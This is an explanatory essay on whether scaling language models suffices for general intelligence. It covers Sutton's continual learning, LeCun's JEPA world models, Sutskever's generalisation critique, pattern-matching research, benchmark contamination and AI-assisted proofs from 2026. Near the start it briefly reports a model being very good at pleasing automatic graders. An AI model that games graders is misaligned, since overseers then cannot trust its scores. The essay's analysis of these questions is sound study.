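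Some claims were too vague to test. Marcus warned that scaling would run out but gave no date or threshold. After Astra's release, he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" but didn't say how many would count. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review in the newsletter thezvi, offers him some support. It reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. It also describes the model as very good at pleasing automatic graders, so its misreadings may come from what training rewarded rather than from a lack of similar training examples.

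Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports Chollet's statement that any rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI. He had also written in February that scores would rise fast if the laboratories targeted the test. Scores did then rise rapidly, but we cannot tell from the scores alone whether this reflects progress towards AGI or targeting of the test.

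### What the view must now predict

Astra learned unfamiliar games with less experience than most people needed, so critics can no longer base the argument on failure at unfamiliar puzzles. To keep premise 4, they have to claim that Astra practiced a great deal on similar games during training and that its skill at learning doesn't extend far beyond what it practiced. This claim can be tested if critics state beforehand which tasks count as unfamiliar.

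Suppose researchers invent two new kinds of task after a series of models has finished training, and check that untrained people can learn each within an hour. If scaling only adds patterns, the larger models should need about as much experience as the smaller ones to learn either kind. Training the models on the first kind should then raise their scores on it but not on the second. Supporters of scaling should expect the larger models to learn both kinds faster from the start. Researchers who think the models lack a way of learning could accept quick progress within a session if it disappeared afterwards, whereas the stored-patterns view requires the models to fail during the session.

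## The case that a different way of learning is needed

A third group of researchers accepts that language models generalise but objects to how they are trained. These researchers want plenty of compute for their own work, but they think a model that predicts text, practises on prepared tasks and then stops learning will not become a general learner at any size. Unlike the claim that models only store patterns, their argument does not require models to fail at tasks that differ from their training, so GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games does not refute it.

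Researchers who argue for a different way of learning disagree about what is missing. Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think that models stop learning too early. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks models predict the wrong thing. Ilya Sutskever, who once made the compression argument for scaling, now thinks models learn far too little from each example. Evidence for one of these views does not necessarily support the others.

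### Learning that never stops

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, they want to build agents (systems that act towards a goal and observe the results) that keep learning while in use. The large laboratories also use trial and reward, but in prepared environments and mostly before release. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton even objects to the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual.

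Their reason is the big world hypothesis, which they proposed in 2024. It holds that in many decision problems, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that such an agent cannot store everything, so it must take in, keep and discard the right information as it goes.

Suppose an assistant has room to remember the habits of 10 customers, and its firm has 1,000. If its choice of 10 is permanent, it only ever knows 1% of them, but if it can replace the ones it remembers, it can know the 10 it is dealing with this week. A memory a hundred times larger would hold all 1,000 and solve the problem if the world stayed the same. But *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises Javed and Sutton as arguing that the world becomes more complex as more compute becomes available. For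 example, the customers might start using assistants of their own, which would behave in more complicated ways than the customers did.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes a setting in which every agent, whatever its capacity, is limited because it is part of its environment. The intuition is that a complete model of the world would have to include the agent and everything around it. Sutton and Javed apply the same reasoning to simulators, which are also smaller than the world, and call training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

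*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* sets out a rival view based on the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models trained on different kinds of data converge on the same description of reality as they improve. If that is true, training in increasingly varied simulations could converge on whatever generates the real world, and an agent trained there would cope with reality from the start.

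Which view fits better may depend on the task. The procedure for adding columns of digits works no matter how large the world becomes, but no training set contains the prices a firm will set next month. The big world hypothesis is therefore a good reason to think that an assistant needs new information throughout its use. It does not establish that this information has to change the weights, since believers in scaling would put it in the context window.

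Sutton's proposed design is called OaK. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists three special features:

- Every component keeps learning.
- Each weight has its own step size, the amount by which a single correction moves it, and the system learns these step sizes too. A weight that encodes something stable could then change slowly while another changes fast.
- The system continually creates new abstractions, both of situations and of stretches of time.

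Sutton also argued in June 2026 that generative AI cannot evaluate its own outputs and so cannot make real discoveries. That year's mathematical results count against a broad reading of this claim, though when a separate program checks each step of a proof, that program does part of the evaluating. The Decoder reports that Oak Lab hopes eventually to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as it acts, and to run it on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Oak Lab has no public result in which its agents beat language models on a general test.

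### Predicting states instead of words or pixels

LeCun told a Paris audience in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence*, 2026). He wants to build world models, systems that predict how a situation will develop and how an action would change it. An agent with such a model could simulate actions before choosing one.

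Text suits prediction because a network can assign a probability to every token in a fixed list. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A network that predicts the frame pixel by pixel also spends effort on details that nothing in the video determines, such as the exact position of every blade of grass behind a moving ball. LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of the missing part. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a project on which LeCun worked at Meta, trained a video version as follows:

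1. Software cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels in area, and removes some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns each remaining block into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these vectors and the positions of the gaps, and predicts the vectors of the missing blocks.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the correct vectors. Its weights are a running average of the encoder's weights.
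5. The penalty is the total absolute difference between the predicted and correct vectors for the missing blocks. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

The copy in step 4 is there to keep the encoder from giving every clip the same vector. That might happen if training could adjust both sides of the comparison freely, and the penalty would then fall to zero even though the network had learned nothing.

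The method also improves with scale. The researchers used over a million hours of video. Increasing the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 point, and enlarging the encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters added 1.5 points. Longer training and sharper, longer clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points, for an average accuracy of 88.2%. So LeCun disagrees with the large laboratories about what to scale.

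To control a robot arm, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video. The predictor takes the current frame and a movement of the arm, and predicts the vectors of the next frame. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the system samples many possible movements, predicts the result of each, and picks the one whose predicted vectors are closest to those of the picture. It makes that movement, then repeats the process with a new frame.

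The researchers tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in the training video. They compared it with Octo, which had learned to imitate robot movements from more than a million recordings. Each figure below is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
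| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

A comparison with Cosmos, a video generator, bears more directly on LeCun's argument. Cosmos had trained on 20 million hours of video, but in one laboratory it never picked up and placed the cup or the box, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded with the cup in 80% of trials and with the box in 50%. V-JEPA 2-AC also considered ten times as many candidate movements, yet it chose each movement in 16 seconds, while Cosmos took four minutes. This is good evidence that abstract prediction helps robots plan. However, the two systems also differed in design and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prediction target.

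The robot needed a lot of help from the researchers, who tried camera positions by hand until one worked and supplied pictures of two intermediate stages for the pick-and-place tasks. Prediction errors accumulate over several steps, which makes long plans unreliable. To answer questions about videos, the researchers connected the encoder to a language model. The combined system had the best results for its size on several tests. This suggests that JEPA can add to a language model, but it gives little evidence about whether JEPA could replace one.

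LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. Work by LeCun and others that year included LeWorldModel, a JEPA with only about 15 million parameters. French Tech Journal relays a claim that it plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pre-trained models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's prediction target but found current models brittle. In September an AMI Labs vice-president said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. No JEPA system has beaten language models on a general test in any public result, and robot trials like these could not settle the matter.

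Other builders of world models reject part of LeCun's design. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, also predicts changes in an internal description, but then reconstructs the video. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), this lets researchers check the predictions against what happens. The check matters because a JEPA's encoder determines what its vectors describe. A low penalty shows that the predictor can forecast those vectors, but they may omit something a later task needs.

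### Learning more from each example

In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever is puzzled that current assistants pass very hard tests, yet one asked to fix a bug may introduce a second, then bring back the first when the user reports the second. Sutskever suggests that developers, without quite meaning to, choose training tasks that resemble the tests. This would do little harm if the models generalised well, but he says they generalise "dramatically worse than people".

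Sutskever compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. More environments would extend the range of skills, but each skill would still depend on heavy practice. Patel describes the alternative as finding an approach that learns from one environment and improves at something else.

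One objection is that evolution gave the second student the equivalent of a long pre-training. Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people an advantage. He recalls a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and still did well on puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. He thinks emotions may work like a built-in value function, which estimates during a task how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, whereas a model in ordinary reinforcement learning may take thousands of steps before it receives a score. But Sutskever expects value functions only to speed up learning that could happen without them, so they do not explain the whole gap. Programming is also too recent for evolution to have prepared people for it specifically.

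Sutskever therefore divides the field's history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research "just with big computers". Text for pre-training is finite, and he does not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He also wants to change the field's goal. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying in the interview that a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagines producing something like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows little but is eager to learn.

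Sutskever's account is the least specific of the three about what should replace the present method, and some of the evidence has changed since he gave it. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, so models no longer always learn more slowly than people within a session. Sutskever could answer that Astra, like the first student in his comparison, did well because it had practised so much, but outsiders cannot check how much it practised.

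They also cannot examine Sutskever's alternative. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has published no score on a general test. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) discussed a possible launch in August, but a model that updates its own weights remained a rumour. The company has raised a reported $8 billion (Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). It does want large computers. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July that it would get access to Nvidia's newest hardware.

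### Earlier barriers that gave way

Supporters of scaling point to an earlier problem that many researchers expected to require an explicit store of common-sense knowledge. In the sentence "The cup did not fit in the box because it was too small", "it" means the box, but if "small" becomes "large", "it" means the cup. In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed pairs like this as a test of machine intelligence, designed so that counting which words occur together would not give the answer. Within about a decade, large language models answered most such questions correctly without any special component. Supporters of scaling expect more compute and data to make learning from few examples and lasting learning possible too.

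The precedent is a good reason to distrust intuitions about what scale cannot do. But it concerns choosing the right words. Pre-training directly rewards a model for that, but not for remembering next month what a user explained today. The precedent is therefore more persuasive against Sutskever, who complains about how well models generalise, than against Sutton. A network with frozen weights cannot update them, however large it is. Sutton still has to show that saved notes and a long context window cannot do the same job as updating the weights.

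If there is a barrier that scale cannot overcome, it should show up in how many examples models of different sizes need to learn a new task. Suppose four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, have to learn a newly invented task. Scale is closing the gap if they need 100, 60, 35 and 20 examples, but not if they need 100, 98, 101 and 99, at least over that range. The scoring should give partial credit because all-or-nothing scoring can hide steady progress.

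Even if more compute and data brought no improvement, that would not show which alternative is right. To show that, a rival method given the same data and compute would have to learn the task from far fewer examples, and keep its advantage as both systems grew. The comparison between V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos is a small step towards such a test, but it covers only robot arms.

A solution may also come from the large laboratories. Transformer notes that language models might reach AGI before any alternative is ready, and Sutskever concedes that scaling is not clearly distinct from finding a better use for compute. OpenAI made o3 by keeping the language model and changing how it used compute. If a laboratory adds lasting learning in the same way, Sutton will have been right that something was missing, but the laboratory will have supplied it without giving up language models.

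## Do trained models retrieve patterns or apply rules?

The disagreement over scaling depends partly on what a model has learned when it gets a new case right. A correct answer alone does not show whether the model applied a rule, because many new cases can be solved by their similarity to training examples. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on artificial tasks in which they control every example, traced calculations inside larger models, and altered familiar test questions to see whether the answers change. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic added another kind of evidence, a series of proofs of previously unproved mathematical statements.

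### An exact definition of pattern matching

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define pattern matching as substitution. Once a learner has observed two pieces of input leading to the same result whenever the rest of the input is the same, it treats them as interchangeable.

Suppose a delivery firm sets its prices in two steps. The sender's town and the parcel's size determine which depot handles the parcel, and the depot and the day determine the price. A learner sees past orders but never the depot:

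| Town and size | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, small | £7 | £9 | £4 |
| York, large | £7 | £9 | ? |

The two rows agree on Monday and Tuesday, so the learner can copy the Leeds price into the empty cell and answer £4. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and give the same result in all of them. Here the contexts are days, and k is 2. "Coverage" is the set of inputs a learner can reach from the training examples through a chain of such substitutions. A learner that only substitutes has to guess on inputs outside this set. Coverage depends on the data, not the model, so researchers can work out before a test which questions pattern matching could reach.

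They trained GPT-2-type models, an older OpenAI design, on two-step tasks of this form. They replaced the towns, depots and prices with random tables over 50 tokens, which removed shortcuts such as 3 + 5 = 5 + 3. With 10,000 training examples, the models learned questions with many shared contexts much sooner than questions with few. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training went on. At around 20,000 examples, the models went abruptly from failing on new combinations of familiar steps to getting almost all of them right. There were about 61,000 combinations in all, so the models could handle roughly two thirds of them without having seen them.

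Chang and colleagues also proved that the number of examples needed to learn the task by substitution grows as n^c, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of tokens the tables use, c = 2.5 − 0.5/k, and k is the number of shared contexts the learner requires before it treats two fragments as interchangeable. The exponent is 2 when k is 1 and approaches 2.5 as k increases, so doubling n multiplies the data needed by between 4 and about 5.7. The exponent measured in the experiments was 2.26, which means a factor of 4.8. Any learner would need about four times the data, because the tables are random and doubling n quadruples the number of entries to learn. Learning by substitution therefore takes more data than the minimum, but the excess grows slowly.

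Larger networks did not slow this growth. On their conference poster, Chang and colleagues report exponents of 2.13, 2.26 and 2.28 for models with 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They report 2.00 for Mamba, a network of a different design.

This supports one part of the stored-patterns view, since adding parameters did not change how fast the need for data grew. However, the researchers had deliberately removed every other way to generalise. In ordinary tasks, they note, a model can also use a property that holds for all inputs, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition, or reuse one operation in several places. The experiment therefore measures how much data pattern matching needs, but it doesn't establish how much language models rely on pattern matching.

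The same models failed at a slightly different task. Suppose the parcel's size affects the price directly as well as through the depot. Leeds-small and York-large may then cost different amounts on the same day even if they share a depot, so the learner can only swap fragments with the same size and has to learn the equivalences separately for each size. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. Their models did not master the task even when trained on 50,000 of the 61,000 combinations, and enlarging the network to 1.5 billion parameters made no significant difference. One model reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but the researchers found that it represented each depot separately for each size.

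Training the models to write out intermediate results reduced the data they needed for multi-step tasks, but did not fully resolve path ambiguity. The researchers suggest path ambiguity may be one reason language models have struggled with complex planning, where an early choice often affects the outcome in several ways, but they did not test planning.

### Rules that arrive late, and exceptions that stay

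A network that fails on new cases may still learn the rule if training continues. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on part of a table of modular, or clock-style, arithmetic. The networks soon got every training example right but nearly all the others wrong. After further training, in one case for about a thousand times as many steps, they got almost all the unseen examples right. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

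Neel Nanda and colleagues later analysed a network that had learned modular addition in this way. It represented each number as an angle and added numbers by adding angles, much as turning a clock's hour hand five hours past nine gives two o'clock. The network developed this method gradually, but it still scored poorly on new examples during that time because stored answers dominated its output. Training penalised large weights, and the rule fits all the examples with smaller weights than stored answers do, so training eventually removed the stored answers.

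Grokking shows that a network can go from memorizing its training examples to applying a rule without new data or a new design. But grokking experiments repeat one small set of examples thousands of times, whereas a language model is trained on most of its text only a few times. It is unclear how often the same shift happens in pre-training.

A language model also needs to keep some of its stored answers. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, give the example of English verbs. A rule turns "jump" into "jumped", but a speaker has to memorise "went". In their mathematical model, each training example is a list of random numbers with the label +1 or −1. For most examples, the label is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the numbers, which is the rule. For the remaining fraction ε, the label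 is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and these examples are the facts. The training data does not mark which examples are facts.

With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.2, the rule determines 800 labels and coin tosses determine the other 200, the "facts", about 100 of which contradict the rule. A learner that has only the rule gets new examples right but half the facts wrong, while one that only stores examples recalls every fact but has to guess on anything new. Farné and colleagues find that a network with enough spare parameters can both learn the rule and store the facts that contradict it. A penalty on large weights affects how the network divides its capacity between the two. The penalty that gives the most accurate rule often leaves some facts unlearned, and only certain designs get the best results on both. In trials with images, this conflict was much smaller in deeper networks that learned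 their own features.

Unlike the older experiment with random labels, this model shows one network both memorising and generalising, though with random numbers and a very simple rule. Showing that a model has memorised some examples is therefore not evidence that it lacks a rule for the rest.

### Which one decides the answer

A language model may contain both stored answers and more general methods. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two produces a model's answers at many points during training. They used OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of models whose developers publish copies saved along the way.

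One test reversed the labels in eight standard datasets for classifying text by sentiment or topic. For example, a prompt would label "a great movie" as negative and "terrible film" as positive, then ask for the label of "a smile on your face". A model answers "positive" if it keeps the labels it memorised in training and "negative" if it follows the new examples. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the small models consistently kept the memorised labels, while the large ones often followed the examples. This is some evidence that scale makes a model less bound by what it has stored. But following the reversed labels also depends on stored knowledge, since a model has to recognise that a smile is positive before it can reverse the label.

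Most surprisingly, models switched back and forth during training between continuing a pattern and doing the arithmetic. In another test, the prompt contained three addition and subtraction problems with the answers 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. Continuing the sequence gives 4, but the correct answer is 8. The OLMo3 model with 32 billion parameters scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its results on ordinary tests stayed steady.

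The probabilities that the model gave to the right and wrong answers also swung, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the swings. A single further training step changed almost nothing, and averaging five saved copies of the model reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow methods compete for limited capacity inside the network, and that the most recent training data may determine which one the model uses. Larger models switched less on easy tasks but still switched on harder ones.

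These models had only been pre-trained, so a finished assistant may be steadier, but the differences persisted after some later training. Wen and colleagues picked two saved copies, one that did well on their tests and one that did badly, and trained both on mathematics. The first then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and the second scored 29.8%, although it had been pre-trained on more text. Whether a model "applies rules" can therefore depend on when its developers stopped training, so a single test of one copy is weak evidence about models of that size.

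### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's 2025 study shows a mixture of this kind within one calculation, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made of features that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features influenced the answer, then suppressed or activated some of them in the original model to check that the output changed as expected.

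The path that finds the last digit resembles a table that needs only a hundred entries. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in other kinds of text, such as when the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. The entry therefore works wherever those two digits have to be added, rather than storing the answer to one question.

The path that estimates the answer is closer to pattern matching, because numbers near 36 and near 59 give a sum near 92. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together give the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. The model avoids storing every two-digit sum by splitting the problem into parts, as the school procedure does, but it doesn't carry from one column to the next.

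To add two ten-digit numbers in this way, the model would need an estimate accurate to within 5 in about ten billion, which is nearly the whole answer. The two paths therefore don't work for numbers of any length, although a model that writes out its working can add column by column. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the two numbers, it described the school method with carrying rather than the two paths, so a model's explanation is poor evidence of how it calculated.

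### Altered questions and leaked answers

Few outsiders can look inside the leading models, so most tests involve changing a question and checking whether the model still gets it right. The best-known early example is GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers published in 2024. They turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Models of the time did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as a note that some of the kiwis in a counting problem were smaller than average, lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Those models are now two years old, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

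Later tests of this kind have had mixed results. Wen and colleagues made 200 variants of a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. The OLMo3 model with 7 billion parameters mostly gave the intuitive answer throughout pre-training, while the 32-billion-parameter model began to alternate between the intuitive and correct answers.

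In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, the collection of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. They also made versions that described the key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Across six models, accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 54.5% on the indirect ones. GPT-4o did not get worse, while Qwen3-235B, the best of the six on the original questions, lost 14.6 points. With 100 questions, chance can easily move one model's score by 5 points. The paper's breakdown by subject also gives a different average fall for the same comparison, 11.5 points instead of 7.0. The study suggests that wording affected the accuracy of some of these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, but it provides little evidence about GPT-6 Astra or the Claude models of late 2026.

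Wording might matter partly because of contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a test's questions without having seen them, but its training data contained 14% of the questions with their answers, and it always gets those right. Its score is then 0.86 × 70% + 14% = 74.2%, about four points too high. If half the questions leaked, the score rises to 85%.

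Outsiders can't see the training data, so they rely on indirect measures. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found much of the wording and the right answer for 13.8% of them. This shows that those questions were available, but not that any model trained on them. The researchers also estimated that leaks add about four points to scores, but they used a formula with a fixed factor rather than measuring the gain directly.

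They also hid one of the wrong answers to each question and asked the models to reproduce its exact words. On average the models managed this for 14.2% of the questions, which would be difficult unless they had seen most of those questions before. The paper's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is much less convincing because it includes cases where a model filled in a single missing word, which any good predictor of text can often do.

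Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized*, made small, progressively stronger changes to programming tasks and measured a model's sensitivity by the largest sudden drop in its output quality. Quality tends to drop suddenly after a slight change if the model memorised the answer, and gradually if it learned the skill. They tested eight open models on 19 sets of tasks. StarCoder's sensitivity reached 0.8 on some sets, including APPS, a collection of programming problems that was part of its training data, which suggests that the method can detect memorisation. Yet no model showed much sensitivity on CVEFixes and Defects4J, two sets that programmers had long suspected of leaking into training data. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can mislead, because a model that has never properly learned a topic may also fail when the question changes slightly.

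Even after exact copies of test questions are deleted from the training data, models can still answer from memory. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model theory, describes research in which models pieced together memorised text from several partly overlapping passages. A safer test uses questions whose answers nobody has published. A group of mathematicians called First Proof set AI companies ten such research problems in early 2026, and Scientific American reported that the exercise had highlighted the limits of AI.

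### What the 2026 proofs establish

An open problem is an even stricter test, because nobody has an answer that could leak into the training data. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry claim open since 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

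The claims of autumn 2026 were much larger, and most of them came with proofs in Lean. Lean can check the steps of a proof, but someone has to check separately that the coded theorem means the same as the famous statement.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof of the hypothesis the day after their release. They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) adds that two other tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's own version of the hypothesis.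 Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17 million lines to 76,000, as thezvi reported.

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs of Valiant's conjecture, which dates from 1979 and is usually written VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large grid, and the conjecture implies that there are none for the permanent. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the two proofs appeared about six hours apart and differ in approach. A day later OpenAI published nine more papers. According to Root.cz (2026), OpenAI claims in one to have found exactly how fast the work of multiplying two grids of numbers must grow with their size, and in another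 to have found a faster version of the Fourier transform, a calculation used in much of digital sound and imaging.

| Result | What computers have checked | What people outside the companies have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann Hypothesis | The whole proof, with several independent checkers | The Lean and Mathlib organisations certify the statement and the proof |
| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge reports a complete Lean proof | The certificate does not cover it |
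| VP ≠ VNP | Both companies published Lean proofs, and Anthropic's passed three independent checkers | Experts have welcomed the papers but have not finished reviewing them |
| Grid multiplication and Fourier transform | OpenAI published Lean versions of the main claims | Root.cz mentions no outside review |

Confirming a proof is easier than understanding it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, said that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, International Business Times reports. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. No human mathematician had checked the proof of VP ≠ VNP, according to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented, according to RBC-Ukraine, but specialists need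 time to study both papers.

The certified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis rules out retrieval of a stored answer, but it is less certain how much of the idea was Claude's. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the proof builds on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, which settled a similar question in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method uses a tool from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so the new proof replaces that tool with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. According to the newspaper, Alpöge found this substitute and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, but Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem* (2026) attributes the chain itself to Claude. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts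 it had supplied.

### Known methods in new combinations

A sceptic can accept the proofs and still argue that the models recombined published methods until something worked. Specialists have described several of the results in roughly these terms. In August OpenAI announced ten new results from an early version of Astra, including one on the soficity problem, which concerns the algebra of symmetry. Scientific American reports that the key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. It credits the model with "superhuman patience" in assembling pieces rather than with a profound leap. Andreas Thom, an author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

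Another of the ten proofs extends work by Henry Yuen, who gives a similar account. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the proof starts where his paper stopped and goes further with techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably collectively know. But he also found a leap of intuition in the model's published reasoning and could not see where it had come from.

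A proof checker such as Lean makes this kind of search more powerful, because the model can discard its mistakes. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, with ten plausible moves at each. Trying every complete proof would take 10^40 attempts. If a checker could show after each move whether it was the right one, 400 attempts would be enough. But Lean only checks whether a move is valid, and most valid moves don't help complete the proof. The model still has to pick out the intermediate results worth proving, and its ability to do this is what needs explaining.

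Lean may have played no part in discovering the August results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model translated the arguments into Lean afterwards. OpenAI puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) takes to be the cost per solution. Even if the figure is per solution, it would not pay for a blind search through so many possibilities.

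Many of these proofs can therefore plausibly be described as recombination, but that does not reduce them to retrieval. To use a method from 2016 on a different problem, a model has to recognise that the method's conditions hold there and adapt the details. Human mathematicians also work largely by applying known methods to new problems. The May result is the clearest case, since Quanta Magazine reports that nobody had successfully applied those ideas to that problem before. In the terms of Chang and colleagues, this means the training data held few or no shared contexts to show that the substitution would work. Their definition covers only tasks with fixed-length inputs and single-token answers, so it does not define coverage for a proof. Even so, similarity to past cases is a poor explanation of a success that had no close precedent.

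A new general method would be even stronger evidence. Root.cz reports that many of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers in any number of dimensions. It infers that AI is now creating general mathematical tools. Specialists will have to establish how much of the framework is new before it can count as this kind of evidence.

The proofs also come from mathematics, a field with many practice problems whose solutions can be checked. A model may therefore have learned to use mathematical methods while still staying much closer to its training examples in other fields.

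Knowing which problems the models failed to solve would help to settle how much of their mathematical ability comes from recombining published methods, which a list of successes alone cannot show. If they mostly fail on problems that no published method comes close to solving, and succeed on problems that only require combining two or three methods, then recombination would account for most of that ability. Willison pointed out that OpenAI did not reveal how many problems it had tried without success. Aaronson, in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, was surprised that OpenAI's later mass release of proofs did not include a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis had posed about quantum computers, and he assumes that the company tried it.

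## How much a conversational system has to store

A system that only retrieved its answers would need to store every answer it might have to give. Calculating how much storage that would take is therefore another way to judge whether a system retrieves, without inspecting its internals or altering test questions. Philosophers first made this argument about an imaginary machine, and researchers have since measured how many bits real language models can store.

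### A reply for every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for a person in typed conversation. Its programmers list every string of sentences that two parties could type in an hour, and keep the strings in which one party always replies sensibly. English has a finite number of words, so the list is finite. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine repeats the process with the strings that begin with A, B and C. The programmers might give the machine a consistent personality by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

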